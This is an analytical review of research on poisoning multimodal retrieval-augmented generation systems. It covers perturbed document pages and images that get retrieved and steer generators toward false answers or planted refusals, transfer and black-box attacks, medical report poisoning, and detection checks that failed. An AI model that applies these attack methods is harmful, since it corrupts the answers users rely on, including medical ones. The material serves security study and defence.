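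Shereen and colleagues tested three retrievers. CLIP is the oldest and was not trained to search documents. ColPali is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 118,695 pairs of questions and pages. GME, with 2.2 billion parameters, is based on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL and was trained for many kinds of search across text and images (*GME*, 2024). CLIP and GME produce one embedding per page and use cosine similarity, while ColPali produces many embeddings per page and uses MaxSim.

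The generators were InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and SmolVLM, in versions with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The attacker had white-box access to both the retriever and the generator. It could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, so the poisoned page looks almost identical to the original.

### From one question to all of them

The table shows how often the poisoned page ranked first and how often it ranked in the top five. Each range covers results for the three generators, because the attacker tuned a separate page for each pair of retriever and generator.

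| Questions under attack | CLIP: first | CLIP: top five | ColPali: first | ColPali: top five | GME: first | GME: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% | 40–60% | 80–100% | 60–80% | 100% |
| Two, with different false answers | 100% | 100% | 50–60% | 70–80% | 40–50% | 60–70% |
| Five related questions, with the same reply | 80–88% | 80–92% | 12–20% | 56–72% | 20–24% | 56–68% |
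| All | 90–98% | 99–100% | 0% | 5–6% | 0% | 13–19% |

Shereen and colleagues repeated each attack from five different starting pages. Each single-question figure therefore comes from five trials, and 40% means two of them. The figures for two questions come from ten trials and those for five questions from 25. For the global attack, they tuned each page on 80 questions and tested it on the other 20, which gives 100 trials. Only the global attack was tested on questions the attacker had not seen. This hardly mattered with CLIP, because the attack did about as well on the 20 new questions as on the 80.

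In the local attacks, the retriever never fetched the poisoned page for a question outside the target group.

For the two newer retrievers, the page ranks first less often as the group grows. The similarity formula explains why this should happen with a retriever like GME. A page placed exactly in the middle of n questions, whose average similarity to each other is s, has this cosine with each of them:

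√[(1 + (n − 1)s) / n]

With s at 0.219, the value measured for captions in ImageBind, the result is 1 for one question, 0.78 for two, 0.61 for five and 0.48 for 80. If a genuine page scored 0.7, a poisoned page could beat it for one or two questions but not for five or 80. Five related questions would resemble one another more than these captions do, so they would be somewhat easier to cover.

CLIP follows a different pattern. The page always ranked first when the attack targeted a single question, less often when it targeted groups of five, and more often again when it targeted all questions. The loss may explain this, because an attack on five questions has to move the page close to them while keeping it away from similar questions in the same region, and an attack on all questions doesn't have that second constraint.

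The global result on CLIP looks less impressive given how poorly CLIP performed without an attack. It ranked the right page first for only 21% of the questions, against 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. The attack reduced CLIP's figure to between 2% and 4% and left the other two unchanged. CLIP still placed the right page in its top five for 43% of the questions, down from 44%. Someone building a document search system today would have little reason to choose CLIP, although it is still widely used for photographs.

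Shereen and colleagues repeated the extreme cases on ViDoRe-V2-ESG, which has 52 questions and 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' reports on environmental and social matters. The single-question attack put the page first in every run with all three retrievers, so the newer retrievers' lower rates on the AI set may partly reflect the one question chosen from it. The global page ranked first for 71% to 73% of held-out questions with CLIP, 4% to 5% with ColPali and none with GME.

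### Controlling the reply

The reply scores measure how similar the generator's replies were, on average, to the attacker's target text when the poisoned page was the only evidence. The target text was a false answer about the subject in the one-question and two-question attacks, and a fixed refusal to reply in the five-question and global attacks.

This choice affects how to read the scores. A false answer about neural networks shares much of its wording with the true one, so failed attacks on one question still scored about 0.46. A refusal shares no wording with an ordinary answer, so failed global attacks scored about 0. A score of 0.5 therefore indicates near-total failure in a one-question attack but a substantial effect in a global one.

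| Questions under attack | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.89–1.00 | 0.55–0.80 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Two, with different false answers | 0.88–0.93 | 0.57–0.66 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Five related questions, with the same reply | 0.83–1.00 | −0.02–0.46 | 0.78–1.00 |
| All | 0.96–1.00 | 0.44–0.97 | 0.99–1.00 |

The bottom row shows that it is easy to make generators refuse to answer. A page tuned for GME made all three refuse almost word for word, whatever the question. But the global attack on GME failed entirely at retrieval, because GME never ranked that page first and a system that fetches one page would never have passed it to the generator.

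Attackers had more trouble meeting both conditions at once with ColPali. On the ESG set, the single-question page always ranked first, but the replies scored only 0.40 to 0.46 on average. Shereen and colleagues suggest that the procedure can't balance the two parts of the loss with this retriever. The best run with each generator still scored at least 0.82, so a local attack on ColPali is possible, but an attacker might need several attempts.

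The five-question attacks also affected questions outside the group. When the researchers gave the generator the poisoned page for those questions, its replies moved towards the refusal, with similarities up to 0.57. The generation sum over Q⁻ should have prevented this. Users would not have seen these replies in the tests, because the retriever never fetched the page for those questions.

The ColPali figures from a separate set of trials conflict with the main results. In these trials, the system did its own retrieval and passed one page to SmolVLM. Under the global attack, the replies scored 0.93 with CLIP and 0.00 with GME, which is consistent with the retrieval results. With ColPali they scored 0.98, which would be impossible if ColPali never ranked the poisoned page first. The single-question attack on ColPali scored −0.11, although the poisoned page ranked first in three of five runs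 in the main results. The paper gives no explanation. One of the tables may contain a mistake, so for now GME is the more reliable example of a retriever that resists the global attack.

### Does a small modality gap explain the resistance?

Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to the modality gap. They plotted 100 questions and their pages in two dimensions for each retriever. CLIP's questions and pages form two separate clusters, while those of ColPali and GME are mixed together.

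The explanation is consistent with the geometry of the gap, but the plots are weak evidence for it. They compress hundreds of dimensions into two with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances. ColPali doesn't represent a page as a single point, so the researchers had to construct one from a modified MaxSim score. They also report no numerical measure of the gap.

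*Fill the Gap* (Role, Meyer and Amblard, 2025) reports such measures for the same version of CLIP, using a mixed collection of 2,500 photographs and their captions. A caption's nearest neighbour was another caption about 416 times as often as it was a picture, and the highest-ranked picture came 732nd on average. The same test on ColPali and GME would show how much smaller their gap is.

It would be particularly useful for GME because the model GME started from, Qwen2-VL, has a gap. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) found a clear separation between Qwen2-VL's text and image embeddings, and that further training on text alone reduced it. If GME has little gap, the reason is probably its retrieval training rather than its use of one model for both text and images.

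The three retrievers also differ in many ways besides the gap. ColPali and GME are larger than CLIP, were trained on documents, and find the right page about three times as often. When a retriever gives genuine pages high scores, a poisoned page is harder to rank above them, whatever the size of the gap. A better experiment would change the gap and keep the model the same. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports two suitable copies of one CLIP model, fine-tuned at different temperatures. The first has a gap of 0.88 between its average image and text embeddings, and the second has a gap of 0.007. If the gap is what matters, the global attack should work on the first and fail on the second, provided that both copies match genuine pairs about equally well.

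### What the ColPali ablation adds

Shereen and colleagues did test another possible cause, ColPali's scoring method. They replaced MaxSim with three alternatives and measured how often the global page ranked first.

| Score | How it combines the similarities | Poisoned page first |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSim | Best-matching patch for each piece of the question | 0% |
| Softened maximum | Mostly the best-matching patches | 15% |
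| Average | Average over all patches | 25% |
| Cosine of averages | One average embedding for the page and one for the question | 5% |

A second version gave ColPali the image without a text prompt. The results were the same, except that the softened maximum fell to 5%. All the figures are multiples of 5%, as they would be for one run on 20 questions, so 5% probably represents a single question.

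An invented example shows why MaxSim might help. Suppose a question has two pieces and each page has four patches.

| Page | Similarity of its patches to piece 1 | Similarity of its patches to piece 2 | Sum of best matches | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Poisoned | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For each piece of the question, the genuine page has a patch that matches it closely. MaxSim counts only those patches, while averaging includes the rest of the page, which lowers the page's score. A poisoned page that moderately resembles everything therefore outranks the genuine page only when the retriever averages.

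Both averaging scores use the product of the question's average embedding and the page's, but they can rank pages differently because the cosine version also divides by the length of the page's average. That length is greatest when all the patches point the same way. The fall from 25% to 5% therefore suggests that much of the attack's success under plain averaging came from making the patches alike rather than from bringing the page closer to the questions.

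Shereen and colleagues conclude that the scoring method only partly explains ColPali's resistance. This is reasonable, since the poisoned page still lost for at least 15 of 20 questions under every score. GME also supports this conclusion, because it resisted the attack with ordinary cosine similarity. But the developers trained ColPali for MaxSim, and the ablation results don't include how well it found genuine pages with the other scores. If it found them less often, the poisoned page had weaker competition. The ablation also leaves the embeddings unchanged, so it doesn't test the explanation based on the gap.

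If MaxSim provides much of the protection, later retrievers that keep ColPali's design may share it. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists ColQwen3 and the much smaller ColModernVBERT among these retrievers.

### The same retriever against a less restricted attacker

ColPali was more vulnerable to a global attack in an earlier study. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) tuned a page on about 30,000 questions and tested it on 3,610 new ones, in a collection of 1.2 million Wikipedia pages. They tested ColPali and DSE, a retriever that, like GME, builds on Qwen2-VL and produces one embedding per page. The poisoned page ranked first for 10.3% of the questions with ColPali and 11.8% with DSE. It ranked in the top ten for 26.4% with ColPali and 41.9% with DSE.

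These rates are higher than Shereen and colleagues' 0% even though the page had over a thousand times as many competitors. Zhuang and colleagues' attacker had the advantage of being able to change the pixels without limit, tuning on far more questions, and not having to control a generator's reply. Their study also used a slightly older version of ColPali. The only collection both studies used was the AI set. There, a page that Zhuang and colleagues had tuned only on the Wikipedia questions reached ColPali's top five for 12% of the questions, about twice the rate in Shereen and colleagues' tests.

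Success on unfamiliar collections varied widely. With DSE, the same kind of page reached the first five results for 69% of questions about scanned industry documents but only 1% of those about French environmental reports. Adding 100 pages, each tuned to a different cluster of questions, raised the rate on the AI set to 30% with ColPali and 54% with DSE.

When Zhuang and colleagues targeted groups of ten closely related questions that they knew in advance, the page ranked first every time with both retrievers. In Shereen and colleagues' tests with groups of five, the rate was 12% to 24% for the newer retrievers. Here too, the unlimited pixel changes and the lack of a generator probably helped Zhuang and colleagues' attack. The similarity of the questions probably helped as well, since ChatGPT had written nine of each ten as variations on the first.

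Attacks on a known group of questions needed only small changes to the page, such as a patterned margin covering 3% of it. To influence new questions of every kind, the attacker had to alter the page visibly. Global attacks on the newer retrievers are therefore still possible, but they seem to require pages that look damaged, or many pages, and to leave most questions unaffected even then.

### The two strategies side by side

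A global attack can spread false beliefs across many questions without causing loss of service. The attack in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* adds 40 entries, one for each cluster of similar medical images, so it covers many patients' scans without the attacker knowing the questions. Its texts contain plausible errors, such as describing a "massive" finding as "moderate". On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, GPT-4o's accuracy was 89.6% without poison, averaged over retrievers, and 77.9% with poison when CLIP was the retriever. This attack does less damage to accuracy, and the attacker can't choose the answer to any particular question.

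The strategies also require different levels of access to the models. The local attack by Liang and colleagues needs none. The global attacks by Ha and colleagues and by Shereen and colleagues worked only when the attacker could compute how pixel changes affect the retriever. Shereen and colleagues also tried global attacks without access to the models, and all of them failed.

None of these studies measured how long users take to notice an attack, so the last row of the table is an inference from the kinds of replies.

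| | Local attack | Global attack |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A false belief about one subject | Usually loss of service, through refusals or missing evidence; in the medical attack, plausible errors across many cases |
| Entries needed | One per question in some studies, five in others | One or five with CLIP; 40 in the medical attack; with ColPali and DSE, even 100 pages left many questions unaffected |
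| Access needed | None for some attacks, though access to the retriever makes them more reliable | Usually white-box access to the retriever, and to the generator as well if the attacker wants a chosen reply |
| Effect on other questions | None in Shereen and colleagues' tests, where the retriever fetched the page only for its targets | Intended to affect all of them |
| How soon users would notice | Probably late, when someone who knows the right answer asks that question | Almost at once if every reply is a refusal; later if the answers are wrong but varied |

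## What must the attacker know about the models and the questions?

Nearly all the global attacks described so far required access to the retriever, and most of the local ones required knowing the question. An outsider may have neither. An attacker who can't inspect the system's models can try a transfer attack, tuning the poisoned entry on a substitute model in the hope that it also works on the real one.

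### Two findings on transfer

Ha and colleagues used the false pictures they had perturbed for CLIP, unchanged, against two other retrievers, OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP) and SigLIP (a similar model with a different training objective). They report that the local attack remained effective against both and roughly halved the retrieval of genuine entries. Their abstract mentions four retrievers, but they name only three in the experiments, including CLIP.

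The paper reports that the global attack transferred less well. It gives no success rates, only a plot in which the embedding of the global picture shifts considerably from CLIP to OpenCLIP. Weaker transfer is plausible, since the region of embedding space where questions lie differs between models.

Shereen and colleagues found that their attack did not transfer to other models. A page tuned on one retriever and one generator never reached the top five results when tested on a different pair, whether it targeted one question or all of them.

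Ha and colleagues perturbed a picture that already illustrated a false answer to the question, and its caption stated that answer. Shereen and colleagues instead perturbed a page that was irrelevant to every question, so their attack depended entirely on the pixel changes. Perhaps the false content also works against other models, while the pixel changes do not.

### False content and pixel changes

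Ha and colleagues' results for OpenCLIP allow a partial test of this explanation. The table shows the results of their local attack on MultimodalQA without a reranker, with captions written by GPT-4 or the smaller Mistral-7B.

| Caption writer | Perturbation | Poisoned entry retrieved, CLIP | Poisoned entry retrieved, OpenCLIP | Attacker's answer, CLIP | Attacker's answer, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
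| GPT-4 | None | 36.0% | 44.8% | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4 | Tuned on CLIP | 88.8% | 52.8% | 56.8% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.6% | 24.8% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Tuned on CLIP | 100.0% | 69.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |

With GPT-4's captions, most of the apparent transfer to OpenCLIP comes from the ordinary black-box attack, which needs no access to any retriever. OpenCLIP retrieved the unperturbed false entry for 44.8% of questions. The perturbation added 52.8 percentage points on CLIP but only 8 on OpenCLIP, so about 15% of the gain carried over.

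With Mistral's captions, however, the perturbation added 74.4 points on CLIP and 44.8 on OpenCLIP, so about 60% of the gain carried over. The pixel changes can therefore affect a retriever that the attacker did not tune them for.

The difference in transfer is odd, because the method was the same. The GPT-4 run was also the only one of Ha and colleagues' four versions of the attack in which the perturbation didn't raise retrieval on CLIP to 100%. If that run used a weaker perturbation, that would explain both results, and the 52.8% would understate how well the attack can transfer. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check this.

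A reranker also narrows the difference between the two retrievers. With GPT-4's captions and a reranker that read captions, the perturbation raised retrieval of the poisoned entry from 55.2% to 74.4% on CLIP and to 68.8% on OpenCLIP. A perturbation too weak to make the picture OpenCLIP's first result may still put it in the top five, where the reranker can choose it.

The table leaves out the rate of correct answers because the paper's figures for it conflict. They imply that the OpenCLIP system answered 48.8% of the questions correctly before the black-box attack and 58.4% before the other attack, although the system and the questions were the same.

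### How closely the models are related

Zhang and colleagues provide a better test of pixel changes alone. Their hubs start as randomly chosen photographs unrelated to the query captions, so false content can't help the hubs rank higher. They tuned each hub on substitute models, then added it to the 5,000 COCO images searched by a retriever they had not used for tuning. They also tried an attack that repeatedly queried the target for similarity scores and kept the pixel changes that raised those scores. The table shows how often the hub ranked first.

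| Target retriever | Tuned on the target itself | Tuned on substitutes | Tuned by repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Transfer was almost complete for two of the retrievers and failed for the other two, probably because ImageBind's developers built it on image and text encoders from OpenCLIP. Before the attack, ImageBind ranked the right image first for 48.4% of captions and the vision-transformer version of OpenCLIP did so for 48.5%, so they may be almost the same model for this task. An attacker who tunes a picture on one practically has white-box access to the other.

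The ResNet-50 version of OpenCLIP, which uses an older type of image encoder, was the easiest retriever to attack directly but the hardest to attack through substitute models. How vulnerable a retriever is to an attacker with full access is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable it is to an outsider.

These results fit those of the other two studies. Pixel changes transferred almost fully between models that probably share encoders, partly between CLIP and a separately trained OpenCLIP, and not at all between CLIP, ColPali and GME, which differ in size, design and training. Shereen and colleagues also made transfer harder by allowing each colour value to change by at most 8 levels, half of Zhang and colleagues' limit, and by requiring the perturbation to influence a generator as well.

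Developers often build new retrievers from published ones, so an attacker who doesn't know which retriever a company uses may still be able to tune an entry on the published one from which the company's was built.

### One known model, or a list of candidates

Shereen and colleagues also tested attackers with partial knowledge. In one version, the attacker had the right retriever but the wrong generator, or the reverse. In another, called a model ensemble, the attacker tuned a single page on several retrievers and generators by adding up their losses. The ensemble included either both of the target's models or neither.

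The table shows averages over the nine pairs of retriever and generator. As before, the reply scores don't depend on retrieval, and a failed attack scores about 0.46 if it targets one question and about 0 if it targets all questions.

| Models the attacker tuned the page on | One question: page ranked first | One question: reply score | All questions: page ranked first | All questions: reply score |
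|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's retriever and generator | 76% | 0.87 | 32% | 0.91 |
| The target's retriever, another generator | 76% | 0.45 | 32% | −0.01 |
| Another retriever, the target's generator | 0% | 0.85 | 0% | 0.91 |
| A different retriever and generator | 0% | 0.46 | 0% | −0.01 |
| A set that includes the target's models | 47% | 0.62 | 2% | 0.37 |
| A set without the target's models | 0% | 0.47 | 0% | −0.01 |

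The attacker had to know both the retriever and the generator to get a page fetched and control the reply. An attacker who knew only the retriever could get the page fetched but couldn't control the reply. Knowing only the generator let the attacker write a page that would have controlled the reply, but the retriever didn't fetch it.

Shereen and colleagues describe the global black-box attacks as consistently unsuccessful. This is true if the attacker wants the generator to give the chosen refusal, but the 32% in the second row is an average of about 95% with CLIP and 0% with the other two retrievers. An attacker who knows only that a system uses CLIP could still place an irrelevant page first for nearly every question. If the generator received only that page, it would have to answer without the relevant one, which might be enough for the attacker.

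Tuning a page on a set of candidate models worked for some targets when the set included the models under attack. In the one-question attack, this shared page ranked first in every run with CLIP, two of five with ColPali and none with GME. With full access, the attack's page ranked first in three or four runs with GME. The global attack weakened more, and with CLIP the share of questions for which the page ranked first fell from about 95% to 7%.

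The replies were similarly uneven across generators. In the global attack, the shared page scored 0.88 to 0.90 with Qwen2.5-VL but no more than 0.14 with the other two. This can happen because the losses are added together, so a large improvement on one model can make up for failure on the others. An attacker with a list of candidate models might do better with several pages, one for each likely pair of models, but the study allowed only one page.

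When the set excluded the target's models, the page never reached the top five. The study used only three retrievers, so excluding the target left at most two dissimilar ones for tuning. A page tuned on more closely related models might transfer better.

### Pictures made by prompting

The most successful outside attackers in Shereen and colleagues' study used no perturbation. They asked GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash for an image that a document search would retrieve for a given question and would lead the generator to a given false answer. The paper calls this a black-box attack, though the request named the system's models and the document collection. An attacker might not know these, but naming them probably matters less than giving the question and the false answer.

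For one question, Gemini's images ranked first in every trial with CLIP and GME and in 60% of trials with ColPali, but the replies scored 0.40 to 0.55 on average, close to failure. GPT-5's images ranked first less often, in 20% to 40% of trials, but with CLIP or ColPali as the retriever, the replies scored higher, at 0.64 to 0.88.

Some images met both conditions. One of GPT-5's images ranked first with GME and led SmolVLM to give a reply that scored 0.87. The rates are rough because each attack used so few images, but an attacker can make many images and add the best.

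Shereen and colleagues attribute the partial success to words in the images, which both the retriever and the generator can read. This also supports the earlier explanation of transfer, in a comparison that uses the same retrievers and documents on both sides. GME always ranked Gemini's images first, but it never placed a perturbed page from another retriever in its top five. Written words mean much the same to any model that can read them, whereas a pattern of small pixel changes may affect only one model.

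The approach became less effective as the number of questions grew.

| Questions under attack | Image ranked first | Image in top five | Average reply score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with different false answers | 48% | 68% | 0.71 |
| Five related questions, with a refusal | 1% | 8% | −0.04 |
| All, with a refusal | 0% | 0% | 0.01 |

An image can contain words about two subjects. Ranking first in about half the trials may mean that the image usually ranked first for one of the two questions. No readable text is relevant to every question about a collection, so a global attacker can't rely on content in this way.

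In these results, black-box attacks sometimes succeeded against one or two questions if they supplied relevant content, but never if they relied on pixel changes tuned on other models. The paper oversimplifies this in two conflicting ways. Its discussion of the one-question attack calls black-box attacks ineffective, but its conclusion counts them as successful.

### How many questions does a global attacker need?

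The attacker also needs to know the questions. Ha and colleagues' global attacker tunes the picture on the same questions that the experiment then asks, 125 from MultimodalQA or 1,261 from WebQA. Hardly anyone outside the organisation running a system would have such a list. The near-total loss of accuracy in their study therefore shows what happens when the attacker knows every question in advance.

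For retrieval, this knowledge turns out to be mostly unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues' hub needed only 100 captions, or 0.4% of the total, and the geometry explains why so few are enough. Let s be the average similarity between two questions and n the number of questions in the attacker's sample. The average cosine between the centre of the sample and a new question is then about:

s / √(s + (1 − s)/n)

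The numerator is the average similarity between a new question and the sampled questions. The denominator is the length of the sample's centre, which shrinks as the differences between the questions cancel out. With ImageBind's s of 0.219, the formula gives the following:

| Questions in the sample | Average cosine with a new question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0.47 |

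A caption's own image scores 0.31 on average. In principle, the centre of just ten captions is closer to a typical new caption than the right image is, and collecting more than a hundred adds almost nothing. The attacker's actual image would score somewhat lower than the centre, because the limit on pixel changes prevents it from matching the centre exactly.

The calculation assumes that the sample and the new questions come from the same source. In Zhuang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar document collections, success with one retriever ranged from 1% to 69%, so this assumption can matter a lot.

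It also covers only the retrieval condition. The best evidence on the generation condition is Shereen and colleagues' global test, in which the generators gave the planted refusal to new questions about as reliably as to those used for tuning. A refusal suits any question, so the attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask. Local attackers need to know at least the subject of the question to plant a false answer that fits it believably.

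### Knowing only the topic

An attacker may know that users will ask about cars but not know their exact questions. To test this with ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues tuned a picture on either all the captions that contained a chosen word or one cluster of captions with similar meanings. They divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 such clusters.

The pictures tuned on a word ranked first for 28.6% of the targeted captions and in the top ten for 61.7%. Captions that share a word can describe quite different scenes, so their embeddings are widely spread. The pictures tuned on a cluster ranked first for every targeted caption.

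These results don't show that knowing the topic is enough. The word-based attack was tuned on every caption containing the word, so the test included no new ones, and the cluster-based attack appears to have been tuned and tested the same way. Tuning on half of a cluster and testing on the other half would have been a better test.

The cluster-based attack also affected many captions outside the target cluster. Its pictures ranked first for 8.6% of the general set of captions, or about 2,150, while an average cluster contains 25. Zhang and colleagues call this a modest trade-off. Their objective, unlike Shereen and colleagues', doesn't push the picture away from other captions.

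When users search with pictures, an attacker can target a category of picture instead of a topic, as in Spa-VLM and the class-wide attack in *PoisonedEye*. Ha and colleagues point out that these attacks apply to systems that compare the user's picture with stored ones, so the attacks don't show what an attacker could do to a system that accepts only text.

### Using a sample of the knowledge base instead

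M3Att, the medical attack in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, requires no knowledge of the users' questions or images. The attacker instead has a sample of images like those in the knowledge base. The systems under attack compare a patient's scan with stored scans, retrieve the closest one with its report, and pass both to the generator. Because new patients' scans resemble stored ones, the sample also shows roughly what future query scans will look like.

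For each of the sample's 40 clusters, the attacker finds a typical point, chooses a genuine medical image already near it and perturbs the image to bring it closer. The attacker may then rewrite the report to change the severity of a finding, give a diagnosis that looks similar on a scan, or make the advice less urgent. The researchers chose ambiguous errors because generators with medical knowledge tend to reject or correct obvious ones.

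This requirement reverses the assumption in PoisonedRAG, where the attacker knows the question but can't see the existing entries. The paper suggests that an attacker could get a sample by questioning the system until it reveals retrieved material. Doing this to a hospital's private records would itself be a serious breach, but the attacker might be able to use public collections of medical images instead.

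### Working from similarity scores

M3Att has a white-box form and a form that the paper calls black-box. The latter estimates how pixel changes affect similarity without access to the encoder's internals. For a picture x, a small step size σ and K random patterns of pixel changes u₁ to u_K, the estimated gradient is:

(1/K) Σ [L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ)] / (2σ) · uₖ

L is the similarity between the picture and its target. Suppose L is 0.712 after one random change to the picture and 0.708 after the opposite change. The attacker then moves the picture in the direction of the first change, because it gave the higher similarity. Averaging over many random changes approximates the gradient, which an attacker with white-box access could compute exactly.

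The attacker still needs a similarity score for every trial picture. A public embedding service would provide these scores, but an assistant that returns only written answers would not. This "black-box" attacker therefore has more access than Ha and colleagues' black-box attacker. The researchers report that the method gets poisoned entries retrieved about as often as the white-box form does, and that preparing all 40 pictures takes about three hours on one machine.

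By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' query-based attack achieved almost nothing, even with up to 100,000 queries per picture. Differences in the search method may contribute, but M3Att also has an easier task. It starts with a medical image close to its target, among other medical images, and each picture only has to cover one cluster. Zhang and colleagues' attack has to move an arbitrary photograph towards the region where captions lie and make it outrank the right image for thousands of captions.

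### How much harm M3Att does

On IU-XRay, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, the CLIP retriever ranked a poisoned entry first for 32.56% of queries and in the top five for 75.87%, even though poisoned entries made up less than 1% of the knowledge base. When the researchers raised that share to 8%, a poisoned entry reached the top five for nearly every query.

Each entry is retrieved for only a small share of queries. In one example, perturbing a picture raised the share of queries that returned it in the top five from 0.01% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues' single hub reached the top five for 98.1% of captions in ImageBind, but the modality gap helps it there. When queries and entries are both images, that advantage disappears, and the attacker needs many entries to affect the whole system.

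The next table shows scores before and after poisoning, with SigLIP as the retriever and one retrieved entry per question. The yes-or-no questions are about chest X-rays from IU-XRay and from MIMIC-CXR, a larger collection. The last column shows how consistent generated IU-XRay reports were with the true ones, as judged by language models.

| Generator | Yes-or-no, IU-XRay | Yes-or-no, MIMIC-CXR | Factual consistency of reports |
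|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.9 → 89.1 | 31.7 → 27.8 | 79.1 → 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 → 91.0 | 77.8 → 71.7 | 84.8 → 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.6 → 77.0 | 51.1 → 44.6 | 85.7 → 79.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.1 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 35.1 | 76.2 → 72.5 |
| LLaVA-Med | 48.8 → 44.7 | 68.9 → 58.9 | 84.8 → 68.4 |

The researchers rescaled the scores for yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 100. If a is the share of correct answers and g the share expected from guessing, the score is 100 × (a − g) / (1 − g). When g is one half, a fall of 10 points means that the system answers another 5% of the questions wrongly.

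The same applies to the GPT-4o figures of 89.6% and 77.9% quoted earlier for CLIP, which correspond to 94.8% and 88.9% of questions answered correctly. The 89.6% is also an average over retrievers, so it isn't an exact baseline for CLIP. With Gemini, the score under attack with CLIP is higher than the average without an attack, probably because of this mismatch. The SigLIP results don't have this problem because both figures in each cell come from the same retriever.

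The researchers put the average loss across all tasks at 8.78%. The loss is small partly because the retriever often fetches a genuine entry instead of a poisoned one. On only the IU-XRay questions where it fetched a poisoned entry, GPT-4o's yes-or-no score was 61.5, or about 81% correct. The paper doesn't give GPT-4o's score on those questions without poison, so some of the difference could be because they are harder.

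Poisoning reduced performance more on tissue classification. On CRC100k, a collection of images of bowel tissue, GPT-4o's score fell to 0, the level expected from guessing, on questions where the system retrieved a poisoned entry. When asked to name a tissue type, a generator may copy the label of the most similar example, so a false label there would lead to a wrong answer.

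## Can poisoned entries be found or cleaned before they are used?

All of these attacks put poisoned entries in the knowledge base, usually before anyone asks a question that would retrieve them. A developer could therefore inspect every entry when it is added, or only the few retrieved for a question, and remove any that look suspicious.

Such a check needs a threshold, which will miss poison if it is too strict and remove genuine entries if it is too loose. Because poison is rare, even a low false-alarm rate (the share of genuine entries flagged) can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Liu and colleagues planted 250 entries among the 481,782 on InfoSeek. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 24,000 genuine entries, so even if it caught all the poison, only about one flagged entry in a hundred would be poisoned.

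### Odd wording and fragile pixels

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of n words, its logarithm is:

−(1/n) Σ log p(word | the words before it)

If the language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/10, the text's log-perplexity is 2.3, and at 1/1000 it is 6.9. Attackers who build a text by swapping words until its embedding fits often produce gibberish, which has high perplexity. The attacks on multimodal systems mostly avoid this problem. Local attacks use false captions written by language models, and the caption in the global attack by Ha and colleagues is two ordinary sentences.

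Ha and colleagues' perplexity check scores the system's reply, so it couldn't have found an odd caption. It flagged only replies with a higher perplexity than any reply before the attack. Replies such as "five" and "sorry" are not unusual, and the check caught 0% of both the local and the global attacks.

Their second check, feature squeezing, looks for perturbations. It reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, blurs it slightly and measures how much the model's prediction changes. A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so blurring may destroy its effect and change the prediction a lot. The prediction for a genuine picture should stay much the same.

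The black-box local attack uses no perturbation, so it leaves no such signal. With retriever access, the perturbation only raises the entry's rank, and blurring the picture doesn't change what it shows, such as the number of people. This may be why feature squeezing also caught 0%, again with the threshold at the highest value for clean examples. It is less clear why feature squeezing missed the global picture made with full access, since those pixels directly influence the reply. That attacker could change the pixels without limit, and a strong pattern may survive slight blurring.

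Ha and colleagues then lowered both thresholds to the average for clean examples. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm in the system without a reranker.

| Material | Perplexity | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Local, black-box | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Local, retriever access | 29.6% | 43.2% |
| Global, retriever access | 25.6% | 48.0% |
| Global, full access | 24.8% | 49.0% |

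Neither check separates poisoned material from clean. The perplexity check raised fewer alarms under the global attacks than with no attack. With only 125 questions, the four-point difference for feature squeezing in the last row could easily be due to chance.

Some of these figures are doubtful. The results for the black-box attack match the clean ones exactly, both here and in the two systems with a reranker, even though the attack changed many of the replies. The 49.0% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 125. The failure at the strict threshold doesn't depend on these details.

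### Does the picture match its caption?

A mismatch between a picture and its caption is a more promising signal, because an attacker has to get both past the system. Ha and colleagues tested a filter that flags entries whose picture and caption have low CLIP similarity, the same method that builders of large image-text datasets use to discard bad pairs. They set the threshold on more than 50,000 genuine entries so that it would flag 5% of them.

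The filter caught 0% of the poisoned pairs in all four attack settings. Flagging entries at random at the same rate would have caught about 5%, so the poisoned pictures apparently matched their captions better than many genuine ones did. In the local attack, an image generator drew the picture from the caption, whereas real captions often mention names and dates that a picture doesn't show. In the global attack, the attacker moved the picture's embedding towards the region where CLIP places texts, including the caption.

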